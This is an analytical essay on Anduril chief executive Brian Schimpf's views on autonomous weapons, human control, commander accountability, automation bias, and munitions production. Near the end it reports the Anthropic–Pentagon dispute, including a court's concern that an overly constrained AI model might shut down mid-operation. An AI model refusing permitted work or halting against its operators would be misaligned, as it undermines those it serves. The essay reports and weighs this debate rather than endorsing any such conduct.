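# Brian Schimpf of Anduril on autonomous weapons and human oversight

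## Brian Schimpf, Anduril and the terms of the debate

Brian Schimpf is an American engineer and the chief executive of Anduril Industries, a company that makes drones, missiles, surveillance towers, uncrewed submarines and the software that connects them. He founded it with four others in 2017 and has run it since. Some of its products can find and follow a target with nobody steering them, and some carry explosives. As a result, Schimpf regularly takes part in the debate over autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The debate is about how much of the decision to use force a person has to make, when they have to make it, and who is responsible for the result.

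### From driverless cars to Anduril

Schimpf started out working on driverless cars at Cornell University, where he took a degree in operations research and industrial engineering and founded and led a research programme on autonomous vehicles. Its teams competed in the Grand Challenge and the Urban Challenge, according to the Milken Institute's *Brian Schimpf*, a speaker biography. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, ran both contests in the 2000s, the first across open desert and the second through mock city traffic. Each vehicle had to use its own sensors to work out what was around it and then act, and Anduril's products have to solve more or less the same problem.

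Schimpf went straight from Cornell to Palantir, a data-analysis company with military, intelligence and police customers. In his decade there, he built Foundry, one of its main products, and ended as director of engineering. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Inside Anduril*, a profile for the business magazine Fortune, that Schimpf still cannot discuss some of the work. In Lux Capital's podcast interview *The future of defense manufacturing with Anduril CEO Brian Schimpf*, he recalled that in 2017 people were protesting against Palantir "all the time" and that any national security work was controversial.

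The idea for Anduril came from Palmer Luckey and Trae Stephens. Luckey had sold Oculus, his virtual reality headset company, to Facebook for $2.3 billion. Stephens was an investor at Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, where his job was to find a defence startup worth backing. *Anduril Industries* (Harrison and Maini, 2026), a long company study from the research arm of an investment firm, traces the plan to a 2014 retreat where the two met. Stephens then searched for two years, found nothing he wanted to fund, and concluded that the United States needed a new contractor on the scale of Lockheed Martin. After Facebook fired Luckey, he and Stephens brought in Matt Grimm, a former Palantir colleague of Stephens, and Joseph Chen, an Oculus engineer and the only founder to have served in the armed forces. Schimpf came last, as one of about half a dozen possible recruits whom the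 four invited to lunch at Luckey's house, all of whom joined.

Schimpf was the last founder to join Anduril, and he became chief executive. Grimm told Schimpf that Luckey, Stephens and Grimm himself had each agreed to defer to him: "This is your company." Luckey told Garfinkle that there were no other candidates, and Stephens said the reason was that good engineers want to work for a brilliant engineer. Schimpf took some persuading, and he is the only founder who does not claim that the choice was obvious from the start.

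Luckey remains the public face of the company. He has long supported Donald Trump, which leads many people to see Anduril as a Republican company. Schimpf describes himself as a "minority-opinion Democrat", and Luckey says Schimpf raised money for Joe Biden. When the company lobbies in Washington, Schimpf generally meets with the Democrats and Luckey with the Republicans. So a remark that a newspaper attributes to "Anduril's founder" may well be Luckey's and is poor evidence of what Schimpf thinks.

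### From the Sentry tower to Lattice

Anduril's first product was the Sentry tower, a solar-powered mast with radar, cameras and image-recognition software that watches a stretch of land by itself. The company launched in June 2017 and had to show a working tower to the Department of Homeland Security in late September. Schimpf spent those months in the California desert with a handful of engineers, living out of a trailer and writing code. The demonstration went well, and the towers became Anduril's first sale. US Customs and Border Protection now uses them along the border, despite objections to that kind of surveillance.

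A Sentry tower carries no weapon, but its software could be used for more than the tower. Radar can detect a moving object without identifying it, and a camera can show what the object is once somebody points the camera at it. Software that combines the two for one tower can in principle do the same for fifty towers, or for a drone and a ship. Garfinkle describes the towers as the beginning of Lattice, the program that now runs through all of Anduril's products. Schimpf told Lux Capital that the company had borrowed the approach from Silicon Valley, where firms build one expensive general platform and reuse it for many problems.

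Harrison and Maini describe what Lattice does, and the order of events is easiest to follow with an imaginary case, a hostile drone flying towards a military base:

1. Sensors report. A radar picks up a small moving object, a camera elsewhere on the base catches a speck in the sky, and a radio receiver hears a control signal. Each report has its own errors.
2. Software merges the reports into a track, a single running record of one object with its position, its speed and a best guess at what it is. The operator sees one drone on the screen instead of three unexplained signals.
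3. The operator sets a task. She might ask for a closer look, or assign an interceptor to the drone.
4. The machines divide the work. If several aircraft are available, software works out which one flies where, which sensors point at what, and which is best placed to shoot.
5. Results return. A camera checks whether the drone has come down, the track changes accordingly, and the operator sees the new picture.

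Schimpf groups all this under three headings: sense-making, decision support and autonomous execution. The fourth step is the newest. In May 2023 Anduril launched Mission Autonomy, a version of Lattice that lets a mixed team of machines carry out a mission under human supervision without an operator directing each one. Schimpf said in the Lux Capital interview that an aircraft on such a mission has to manage "hundreds of decisions", including whether the enemy can see it and where to point its sensors for the best shot. He thinks this is very hard for a human pilot and wants software to do it.

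Lattice Mesh, the underlying communications layer, has no central hub, so units in the field can keep sharing data when they lose contact with headquarters. The US Department of Defense awarded Anduril $100 million in December 2024 to expand it. But a system that can keep operating without headquarters might also keep operating after it loses contact with the person who was supposed to stop it, unless its designers make it halt.

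Harrison and Maini admire Anduril and think it may prove the most important of the more than 500 companies they have covered, so their account is better evidence of what Lattice is for than of how well it works. In the intended division of labour they describe, people designate targets and match them with weapons, while software steers the sensors, processes the data and makes recommendations, up to the point of pulling the trigger.

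Whether the operator or the machine chooses each target then depends on how broad a task the operator sets in the third step. If she orders "Shoot down that drone", she has chosen the target herself, while "Keep drones out of this valley until morning" leaves the machine to choose each one. The same sensors, tracks and interceptors could be used to carry out either order.

### Degrees of human control

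Under per-strike approval, often called having a "human in the loop", a person must approve each attack. For example, if a drone's software marks a truck as a possible target, the drone cannot fire until an officer has looked at the picture and authorised the shot.

Under human supervision, or with a "human on the loop", a weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. During a missile attack, for example, a ship's crew might switch a close-range gun to automatic. The gun then fires at each incoming missile without waiting for permission, while a sailor stands by to shut it off.

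With full autonomy there is no such sailor. A crew launches a drone towards an area where enemy radars are operating, and the radio link drops, so nobody can call the drone off. An hour later it picks up a radar signal and dives on the source.

Both the ship's gun and the radar-hunting drone are autonomous weapons, since each selects and attacks targets after activation. People in the debate often forget this. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, criticizes officials and commentators for routinely conflating the various terms and warns that the confusion can lead to dangerous oversights once a weapon is in use.

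### What the Pentagon requires

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the original 2012 version in January 2023. Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "will be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human ..." The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate".

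This rule does not require a person to approve each strike. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator", and sets out how such a weapon can be approved. People can therefore exercise judgment earlier, when designers set a weapon's limits or when a commander decides where and when to release it. Even semi-autonomous weapons, which may engage only targets that an operator has selected, do not need approval for each strike, because the operator may select a group, such as one particular formation of tanks. The operator may not select a type of target, such as every tank of a certain model.

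The directive also has firmer requirements. The Pentagon must test these weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, mission or set of targets change substantially.

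Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews. The exemption that matters most for Anduril covers supervised weapons that defend a base, or a vehicle or ship with people aboard, against sudden or massed attack, provided that they target equipment, not people. A counter-drone system (the sensors, software and weapons that detect, track and stop hostile drones) could qualify if an operator can halt it. An attack drone that searched enemy territory and chose which vehicles to strike would fall outside this exemption and need both approvals.

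Software is harder to classify. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues for treating the whole chain of software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and determines when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, reviewers might have to examine a program such as Lattice as well as the drones it directs.

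The 2023 text was still in force in June 2026. On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and ordered a review every year after that. The update must fit a broader policy that military AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to correct it when necessary, which is closer to human supervision than to human approval of each strike. A week later, in a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a hurried revision might shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment.

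It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton's article on weapons reviews, *Winning by the Rules* (2026), still described the senior reviews as a current requirement. In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently" removed the central rule, the requirement for human judgment. The word "apparently" is warranted, because the memo was about adopting AI faster and was not a new edition of the directive, and both the president and Gallego treated the directive as still in force five months later. In any case, the 2023 wording applied when Schimpf made the statements listed below.

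### Anduril's present scale

Anduril confirmed to Fortune in spring 2026 that it expected revenue of $4.3 billion for the year, up from $2.2 billion in 2025. It is not yet profitable. It had more than 8,000 employees, about twice the 4,000 Schimpf cited to Lux Capital in 2024. In March 2026 the US Army signed a ten-year deal that allows it to spend up to $20 billion but does not commit it to that amount. The company is also building Fury, an uncrewed jet, and Arsenal-1, a large factory in Ohio. Its income depends on a handful of contracts. Schimpf said "We have just outrageously concentrated business" when an employee asked about this in February.

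Anduril's latest funding round raised $5 billion and valued the company at $61 billion. Fortune's articles disagree about when this happened. *Anduril CEO Brian Schimpf says economic warfare is the 'new normal'* (Lazarus, 2026) puts the round in March, but Garfinkle, writing on 6 May, gave the valuation as $31 billion and said the company expected to raise more soon. SiliconANGLE's *Anduril doubles valuation to $61B in new $5B funding round* (2026) reported the round on 13 May as that day's news, so the announcement came in May. March may be when the parties agreed terms, or it may be a mistake.

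### Schimpf's main public statements

Two of the hosts who have interviewed Schimpf have money in Anduril. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, co-led Anduril's May 2026 funding round with Thrive Capital, and Josh Wolfe of Lux Capital said during his interview with Schimpf that his firm was a large investor.

- May 2023: *Plain English*, a podcast from The Ringer, with the journalist Derek Thompson
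- 2023: a forum at the US Senate
- 2024: Axios
- 2024: a16z (investor)
- 2024: Lux Capital (investor); the interview carries no date, but its references to recent events fit that year
- 2025: a16z (investor)
- 2025: Semafor
- May 2026: Fortune, the profile by Garfinkle
- June 2026: Fortune, a conference interview in Aspen that Lazarus reported

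## Who answers when a weapon acts on its own

Schimpf holds that the commander who uses a weapon answers for what it does. He explains this view at some length in a December 2023 statement to a US Senate forum on AI and national security and in *How AI Is Changing Warfare with Brian Schimpf, CEO of Anduril* (George and Schimpf, 2025), an interview by David George of a16z. He thinks it would be unethical to withhold AI from commanders, because it lets them see more and strike more precisely. He wants the law to govern how armed forces use these systems, not how companies develop them.

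### The four premises

Commander accountability is the least controversial of these. Schimpf told George that a commander is "accountable for the impact of those weapons" and that the United States should have this system. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on autonomy policy at the Pentagon, points out in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that US policy, domestic law and the treaties on the conduct of war already require human responsibility for the use of force. In the Senate statement, Schimpf considered the existing frameworks robust, but Deveraux (2026), a monograph on lethal autonomous weapons, identifies the use of these weapons as a gap in Pentagon policy. Deveraux would fill it with rules on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability, so that people shape the terms of each mission.

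Schimpf's claim about better information starts from his description of an army's work as finding the enemy, acting against them and checking whether it worked. Sensors already collect more data than anyone can read. If software sorted it, people could spend their time on context and consequences, which he expects would lead to "wildly better decision-making". His main example is Ukraine, where software sped up the process of spotting a possible tank in a satellite image and getting a person to approve it as a target. This is evidence of speed, but approving targets faster leaves an army worse off if the targets are bad, and he gave no figures on whether the approved targets were more often the right ones.

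Schimpf argues that "it is unethical to not apply these technologies to these problems." This is a serious argument, because if the software does reduce mistakes, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths. But an army could accept the argument completely and still use the software only to inform the people who decide on each shot. Schimpf needs a further reason to justify a weapon that strikes by itself, and the one he gives is lack of time.

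His premise about the law rests on precedent. The Senate statement cited automatic defences aboard ships and missiles that seek out enemy radars, both of which armed forces have used for decades. These are good examples, but their targets are easy to identify. A military radar can be recognised by its signal, and an object flying at a warship at several hundred metres a second is rarely harmless. It is harder to tell whether a truck is carrying shells or flour.

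The law also sometimes restricts development. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids countries to develop chemical weapons, whatever they intend to do with them. Schimpf could fairly reply that autonomy is nothing like nerve gas, since the same software can follow a drone or a lost hiker. But long before a commander uses a weapon, engineers decide whether it will halt if its radio link fails. A law that covered only use would not apply until after they had made that choice.

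### Two rules in one interview

Holding a commander accountable after a strike doesn't settle whether anyone must approve it beforehand. Schimpf's words support two different rules on that question.

Schimpf described to George how an army might take an airfield with waves of drones that find threats and then "pop up to the human to ask to engage or not," so that a person approves each strike. A person also approves the target in the Ukrainian example. In the Senate examples, a commander sets the conditions beforehand, and the weapon then strikes without further approval.

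Schimpf's remarks on counter-drone systems fall somewhere in between. He wants software that merges sensor data, sorts threats from harmless objects, offers "intelligent suggestions" and then carries out the response automatically. This could mean that an operator picks a suggestion and the machine carries it out, or that the machine acts on its own suggestion. He added that there is no choice because the time is too short. If he is right, that is a reason against waiting for a person at all.

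Schimpf acknowledges that he has not set a limit on automation. He said that how far to automate is "a matter of policy and degree and scope", which Anduril will have to work out with the military. The company begins with mechanical, predictable tasks and adds more as trust grows, and he does not want to design anything that "precludes more advanced forms of this over time." The question put to the human in the airfield example is therefore part of an early stage, and Schimpf did not promise to keep it.

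Two of Schimpf's more reassuring remarks do not settle the matter either. He told George that nobody wants "full-blown AI deciding who lives and dies", but they were discussing machines with goals of their own. A weapon that stays strictly within a commander's limits can still select which vehicle to hit, and therefore who dies in it. In Axios' 2024 interview *Anduril CEO*, he was asked when robots alone would wage wars and answered "never", arguing that wars aim to make people give in. An army could accept that view of what wars are for without requiring a person to approve any strike.

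### Ten drones in three minutes

Schimpf's strongest example is the counter-drone system. He says that stopping a drone today often takes three frightened people with minutes to act: one on the radar, one on the camera and one on the weapon. An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of rule matters.

Suppose ten drones fly at a base at 180 km/h, or 50 metres a second, and the radar detects them 9 km out, 180 seconds before they arrive. If one operator must approve each shot in turn, she has 18 seconds per drone to look at the picture, rule out a friendly aircraft and authorise the shot. In practice she has less, because the interceptors need time to fly. If they must hit the drones at least 1.5 km from the base, she has 150 seconds, or 15 per drone. If three people share each decision and lose five seconds at each of two handovers, they have 5 seconds left for judgment. A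 single operator facing thirty drones would also have 5 seconds for each.

Under human supervision, the operator no longer has to make ten decisions, but she has to notice when the system makes a wrong one. If the seventh object is a friendly helicopter, she must spot it among nine real threats and stop the shot in the few seconds between the system's choice of target and the launch. If the system engages several targets at once, she may have to check them all in the same few seconds.

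If the commander sets the conditions in advance, she exercises most of her judgment before the raid. She might order the system to engage anything that arrives between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., flies below 500 metres within 5 km of the base and gives no friendly signal. She need do nothing during the attack, but beforehand she has to choose the height, distance and hours, and find out whether a rescue helicopter ever flies that route at night.

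As a compromise, the software could show the operator all ten drones as one formation and request a single approval, giving her more than two minutes to look at the whole picture. The Pentagon's directive already lets an operator select a particular group of targets. Schimpf's example therefore shows that approving every shot separately quickly becomes unworkable as numbers rise, but not that a person has no time to decide anything. The example also favours automation because shooting down an uncrewed drone kills nobody aboard. The risks are a misidentified aircraft and falling debris. An attack drone targeting vehicles on a road would rarely face a three-minute limit, and there would be people inside the vehicles.

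### The OpenAI partnership

In December 2024, Anduril and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a partnership that also concerned counter-drone work. Schimpf told George that Anduril does no AI model research and plugs in the best models it can find, so it needs suppliers like OpenAI. According to the announcement, carried in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), the partnership would focus on systems that detect, assess and respond to drones in real time, and Anduril would contribute its data on drone threats to train the models. An Anduril spokesperson told Defense One (2024) that the models would help operators assess threats faster and make better decisions. That sounds like advice to a person, though "respond" in the announcement could cover more than advice.

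Tech.co's *Anduril and OpenAI Join Forces to Revolutionize US National Security* quotes Schimpf at the partnership's launch on urgent gaps in air defence. A month later, he defended the partnership more fully to George. He said he was "incredibly proud" of OpenAI for supporting the work publicly and that it would act responsibly and ethically. Applying his ethical premise to a supplier, he argued that a problem this important should have the best people on it.

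Some OpenAI employees were unconvinced, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*. They asked how the company would stop the military from using the technology against crewed aircraft. One accused it of playing down what it means to work with a weapons manufacturer, and another worried about its reputation, while others supported the deal. Management replied that the work covered only defensive systems. The question about crewed aircraft was reasonable, because the announcement listed "legacy manned platforms" among the aerial threats to US forces. A defensive weapon can still fire without a person's approval, and defence is where Schimpf sees the strongest case for automating that decision.

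It is unclear whether OpenAI's partnership with Anduril was still active in 2026. OpenAI reached a separate agreement with the Pentagon in February of that year. Fortune's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was willing to rule out using the company's models to power autonomous weapons, and that OpenAI would keep the models in the cloud and off "edge systems", a category that can include drones. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned over the Pentagon agreement, as Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported, and not over the Anduril deal, which was more than a year old by then.

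OpenAI also joined two defence companies in a Pentagon contest for drone-swarm software. Its technology would only turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Anduril continued its counter-drone business, and in October 2025 the US Army chose it to supply fire control, the software that directs weapons onto targets, as Ames (2025) announced in *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*.

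### Blame without control

Critics of Schimpf's position mostly agree that a human should be accountable, but they worry that the human will take the blame for something she could not control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact to protect the passengers, and Elish argues that in an automated system the nearest operator absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and its makers.

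Human Rights Watch made the legal version of this argument in its 2015 report *Mind the Gap*. A commander is criminally liable for a subordinate's crime if she knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. But a machine has no intentions and cannot commit a crime, so she has no crime to prevent or punish. She is guilty if she sends the weapon to kill civilians, but perhaps nobody is guilty if it kills them in a way she could not have foreseen.

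Schimpf's answer has to be that an autonomous weapon is a weapon, not a subordinate, so the commander is directly responsible for using it. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* takes the same view of the law, but on the condition that responsibility rests on a judgment the commander actually makes. If the machine decides on each target, somebody must identify which other decisions carry responsibility, or there will be an accountability gap. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, likewise proposes using the commander's legal duties to define meaningful human control.

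Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a commander who releases a weapon for one hour, in a defined area, against enemy armoured vehicles. If refugees on farm tractors enter the area after forty minutes and the weapon mistakes the tractors for armour, the commander will never have seen them. She can still answer for allowing an hour when ten minutes would have been enough, or for choosing an area with a road through it. But this accountability is real only if she had the authority to set the limits and knew how often the weapon confuses tractors with tanks. Schimpf's formula, that whoever employs the weapon is accountable, leaves out both conditions.

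*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare (2026)* argues that human decisions under fire have always been opaque, and that software can log the information it used and the options it rejected. These logs would help investigators by providing evidence they seldom get from a frightened soldier's memory. But if a log showed that an operator approved a strike after two seconds, investigators would still have to judge whether that was enough time.

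### Operators who defer to the machine

People tend to accept a machine's output even when they have the means to see that it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. If operators do this routinely, requiring them to approve each strike provides no real oversight.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students did a simulated flying task that required them to watch gauges and respond to certain events. Some had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it caught the event 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for students with no aid. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

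These were students, but trained military crews have made similar mistakes. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a radar-seeking missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system.

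People's knowledge of AI seems to affect how much they rely on it. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. The people who knew least about AI were slightly wary of it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This is some support for training operators properly, because brief training could leave them too reliant on AI.

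Schimpf would presumably reply that a panicked operator with three separate screens also makes mistakes, and that the Skitka experiment compared its aided students with calm people who had time to read their gauges. That is a fair objection, and neither experiment tested anything like ten drones in three minutes. His plan to add sophistication "as you build trust" is harder to defend, because an operator who has watched a system get five hundred targets right has little reason to look hard at the next one. Automation bias is also a problem for critics who would be content with an approval button, because a commander with an afternoon to set careful limits might exercise more judgment than an operator who clicks "approve" every 15 seconds.

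### Whether a machine may kill at all

Some opponents would object even if the weapon never made a mistake. They hold that a decision to kill requires someone who understands what a death is, and that using a sensor and a program to select a person treats that person as an object. Vice President JD Vance made a similar point in May 2026, when he told Air Force cadets that humans, not machines, must make decisions over life and death. Small Wars Journal agrees with him as a matter of moral instinct but separates responsibility from physical execution, so that a machine may carry out force that a human has authorised.

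Schimpf told The Ringer in 2023 that people understand politics and the consequences of a decision in ways that machines never fully will, which puts him closer to the critics than one might expect. The law of war requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. If machines will always be poor at that sort of judgment, a person has to make it before launch, and that judgment goes out of date as the situation changes during the weapon's flight. Schimpf's view of machines is therefore a reason to keep missions short and areas small, though he has not drawn that conclusion in his main public statements.

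In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the treaties on the conduct of war, called for rules on autonomous weapons because their users do not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the force will land. It would ban weapons whose effects are too unpredictable and weapons that target people. For the rest, it wants limits on the type of target, the duration, the area and the scale, along with supervision by someone who can step in. Under those rules a ship's gun could still fire at missiles, and a counter-drone system could probably fire at drones. The committee is therefore close to Schimpf on defence but much further from him on attack. He did not tell George whether he would accept a ban on weapons that target people.

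### Anthropic's refusal

In 2026 the argument shifted from limits on commanders to whether their suppliers may refuse certain uses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not let the Pentagon use its AI for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) traces part of the quarrel to a hypothetical question in December 2025. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were flying at the United States and its models could stop them. Amodei's answer outraged Michael. Like Schimpf's counter-drone example, the question involves a defensive task and almost no time to respond.

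In February Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's "best and final" offer, as Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) described it. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August as unlawful retaliation, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel one by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted the Pentagon's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail.

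Anthropic's stated reason was that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. This judgment about present technology resembles Schimpf's advice to begin with predictable tasks and add more later. Anthropic and Schimpf would differ on where the technology stands now, and possibly on who gets to decide. In Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic*, Palmer Luckey backed the blacklisting and warned that officers would have to check a patchwork of suppliers' private limits before every operation. He said the chain of command, not a company, should be responsible for the use of force.

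Schimpf does not seem to have commented on the dispute. The principle of commander accountability might lead him to agree with Luckey, but it does not require him to, because an officer can be fully responsible for using a weapon even if its maker declines to sell it for a job it cannot do reliably.

### The UN decision

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, with a text due by 2028. About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The agreement does not settle whether the rules will be legally binding. Human Rights Watch called the result "disappointing", according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at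 conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a significant achievement, though she acknowledged that it could be seen less favorably.

Schimpf's Senate position would be compatible with a treaty that restricted how commanders use these weapons, but not with one that banned companies from developing them. Any one member country could block either treaty, because the convention behind the UN talks has 128 members and works by consensus, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

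## China, deterrence and the case for many cheap autonomous weapons

Schimpf wants the United States to keep developing autonomous weapons in large part because of China. At an a16z event in early 2024, he said that China was investing in similar technology and would continue to, so the United States had to lead, partly to establish norms and ethics. He also argues that US forces depend on a few expensive weapons that take years to replace, and that large numbers of cheap autonomous ones would make an attack not worthwhile. He thinks that getting them will require changes in how the Pentagon buys weapons and how manufacturers build them.

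The point about norms is hard to assess because Schimpf did not say which norms he wants and has not set any limit on automation himself.

### China's pace and its factories

Schimpf says little about China's military AI, and most of his evidence concerns speed and industrial capacity. He told George that China runs hundreds of tests a year of hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, while the United States runs four. The best-known official comparison shows a smaller but still huge gap. In October 2021 General John Hyten, then the second-highest US military officer, said that the United States had done nine such tests in five years and China hundreds. Hyten's figure for China covers five years and Schimpf's covers one, though China may have sped up its testing since 2021.

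He also told Lux Capital that by some estimates China has 250 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States. US naval intelligence has put it at about 232 times, though that figure mostly reflects yards that build merchant ships.

These numbers create a problem for Schimpf's strategy, because if the two countries compete to make cheap weapons in bulk, the one with more factories should have the advantage. The best reply is that the defenders would not need as many weapons as China. To take Taiwan, China would have to carry an army across more than 100 kilometres of water, and the defenders would only have to stop it. Schimpf's favourite precedent is the Black Sea, where Ukraine had hardly any navy but, he says, used cheap explosive boats to destroy a third of Russia's fleet and force the rest to stay too far back to matter.

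### Why he wants quantity

Schimpf told Lux Capital that three changes have made large, expensive weapons vulnerable. Many more countries can now strike from hundreds of miles away, sensors can find almost anything, and networks can combine what the sensors detect. He described a destroyer in the South China Sea that fires every missile it has just to protect itself, and asked why it was there. He would rather spread a force across so many machines that none is worth an expensive missile. An enemy might see them all, he argued, but would struggle to deal with 200,000 of them.

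The same logic applies to defence. At the a16z event, Schimpf complained that US forces were firing $2 million missiles at $100,000 threats. His figures probably understate the cost gap, since common estimates are around $4 million for the newest Patriot interceptor and $20,000 to $50,000 for an Iranian Shahed drone.

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows what such a ratio could mean. Iran launched more than 2,000 drones in the first 100 hours, according to figures in *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). At Schimpf's prices, 2,000 drones would cost $200 million, and firing one missile at each would cost $4 billion. That many missiles would roughly equal CSIS's estimate of the entire US Patriot stock. In reality, allies shot down many of the drones, and the defenders had other weapons.

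Comparing the cost of an interceptor with the cost of a drone leaves out the value of what the drone would have hit. Spending $2 million to save a barracks or a radar worth hundreds of millions is sensible, and a rich country can afford to do it many times. The number of interceptors is a more serious constraint, because a country that runs out cannot quickly buy more at any price.

### What the Iran war used up

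Schimpf's best-known numbers concern the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that ships and submarines fire at targets on land. According to Lazarus, he said at Aspen in June that the United States had fired about 850 in four weeks and had been replacing them at about 90 a year. At that rate, replacing the 850 would take 9.4 years. Other sources support both figures. The Washington Post had reported the 850, and CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* puts average purchases over the past decade at 86 a year. By the ceasefire, after 39 days, the total fired had passed 1,000.

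His earlier version was wrong. He told Garfinkle, "We shot a decade of production in about three days," just after a remark about Tomahawks. CSIS estimated that US forces fired 319 Tomahawks in the first six days, or 3.7 years of purchases. The highest early figure, from the defence website 19FortyFive, was 400 in the first 71 hours, which is still less than five years' worth. He was right, however, that about 30 per cent of the stock had gone, since CSIS estimated that the Navy started with about 3,100.

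Another claim from Aspen is much further off. Schimpf said that the United States and Israel had carried out about ten times as many strikes in the war's first month as in the entire 1991 Gulf War. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) counts just over 11,000 targets struck in the first 29 days. (The operation's name is unrelated to Anduril's Fury jet.) Israel's strikes would add to that, but the US Air Force's survey of the Gulf War counted roughly 40,000 strikes. The comparison works better for Tomahawk missiles. US forces fired 288 in 1991, according to Stars and Stripes (2026), so the Iran campaign had used about three times as many by its fourth week.

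The Navy has asked for 785 Tomahawks in its 2027 budget, but CSIS expects the first of these to arrive in March 2030 and the stock to recover late that year. This supports Schimpf's complaint about weapons that take years to replace.

But the same CSIS study suggests that some of the shortage comes from small orders. US forces also fired more than 1,100 JASSMs, an expensive cruise missile launched from aircraft, and CSIS expects that stock to recover within about a year. The Air Force had been buying nearly 500 a year for a decade, so the missile's production line was already busy. The Tomahawk line makes fewer than 200 a year because the Pentagon ordered so few. Larger orders for existing missiles would have prevented that part of the shortage without any new kind of weapon.

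The expensive missiles also helped destroy Iran's air defences, which cheap ones might not have managed. Aircraft could then fly close enough to drop guided bombs. A Tomahawk costs about $3.5 million, while a guided bomb with the same 1,000-pound payload costs less than $100,000. The US defense secretary said that by day 14 only 1 per cent of the munitions in use were long-range ones. Against China, US aircraft might never get that close, in which case the demand for long-range missiles would continue.

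Schimpf says war games "pretty consistently" show the United States running out of key munitions in about eight days of fighting China, though he calls such games questionable. *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), CSIS's report on the best-known public series, partly supports him. The series included 24 games of a war over Taiwan, and US forces used up their long-range anti-ship missiles within the first week. However, they typically fired only around 400 Tomahawks over about three weeks, a small part of the stock. The games also support his doubts about large ships, since the United States usually lost two aircraft carriers, but expensive submarines and bombers were among its most valuable weapons.

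### Who pays when a weapon costs too much

Schimpf blames much of this on the cost-plus contract, which repays a supplier's costs and adds a fee for profit. He told George that it rewards failure: "If it's more expensive, you get more profit."

He runs together two kinds of contract. In the usual form, called cost-plus-fixed-fee, the parties agree on a sum for profit at the start, and it does not normally grow if costs do. A contract that paid a percentage of whatever the supplier spent would work as he describes, but US law bans it. Suppose the two sides expect a new missile to cost $100 million to develop and agree on a profit of $8 million, or 8 per cent:

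| Contract | Supplier's profit if the work costs $80m | Supplier's profit if the work costs $150m |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage of cost (banned) | $6.4m | $12m |
| Cost-plus-fixed-fee | $8m | $8m |
| Fixed price of $108m | $28m | loss of $42m |

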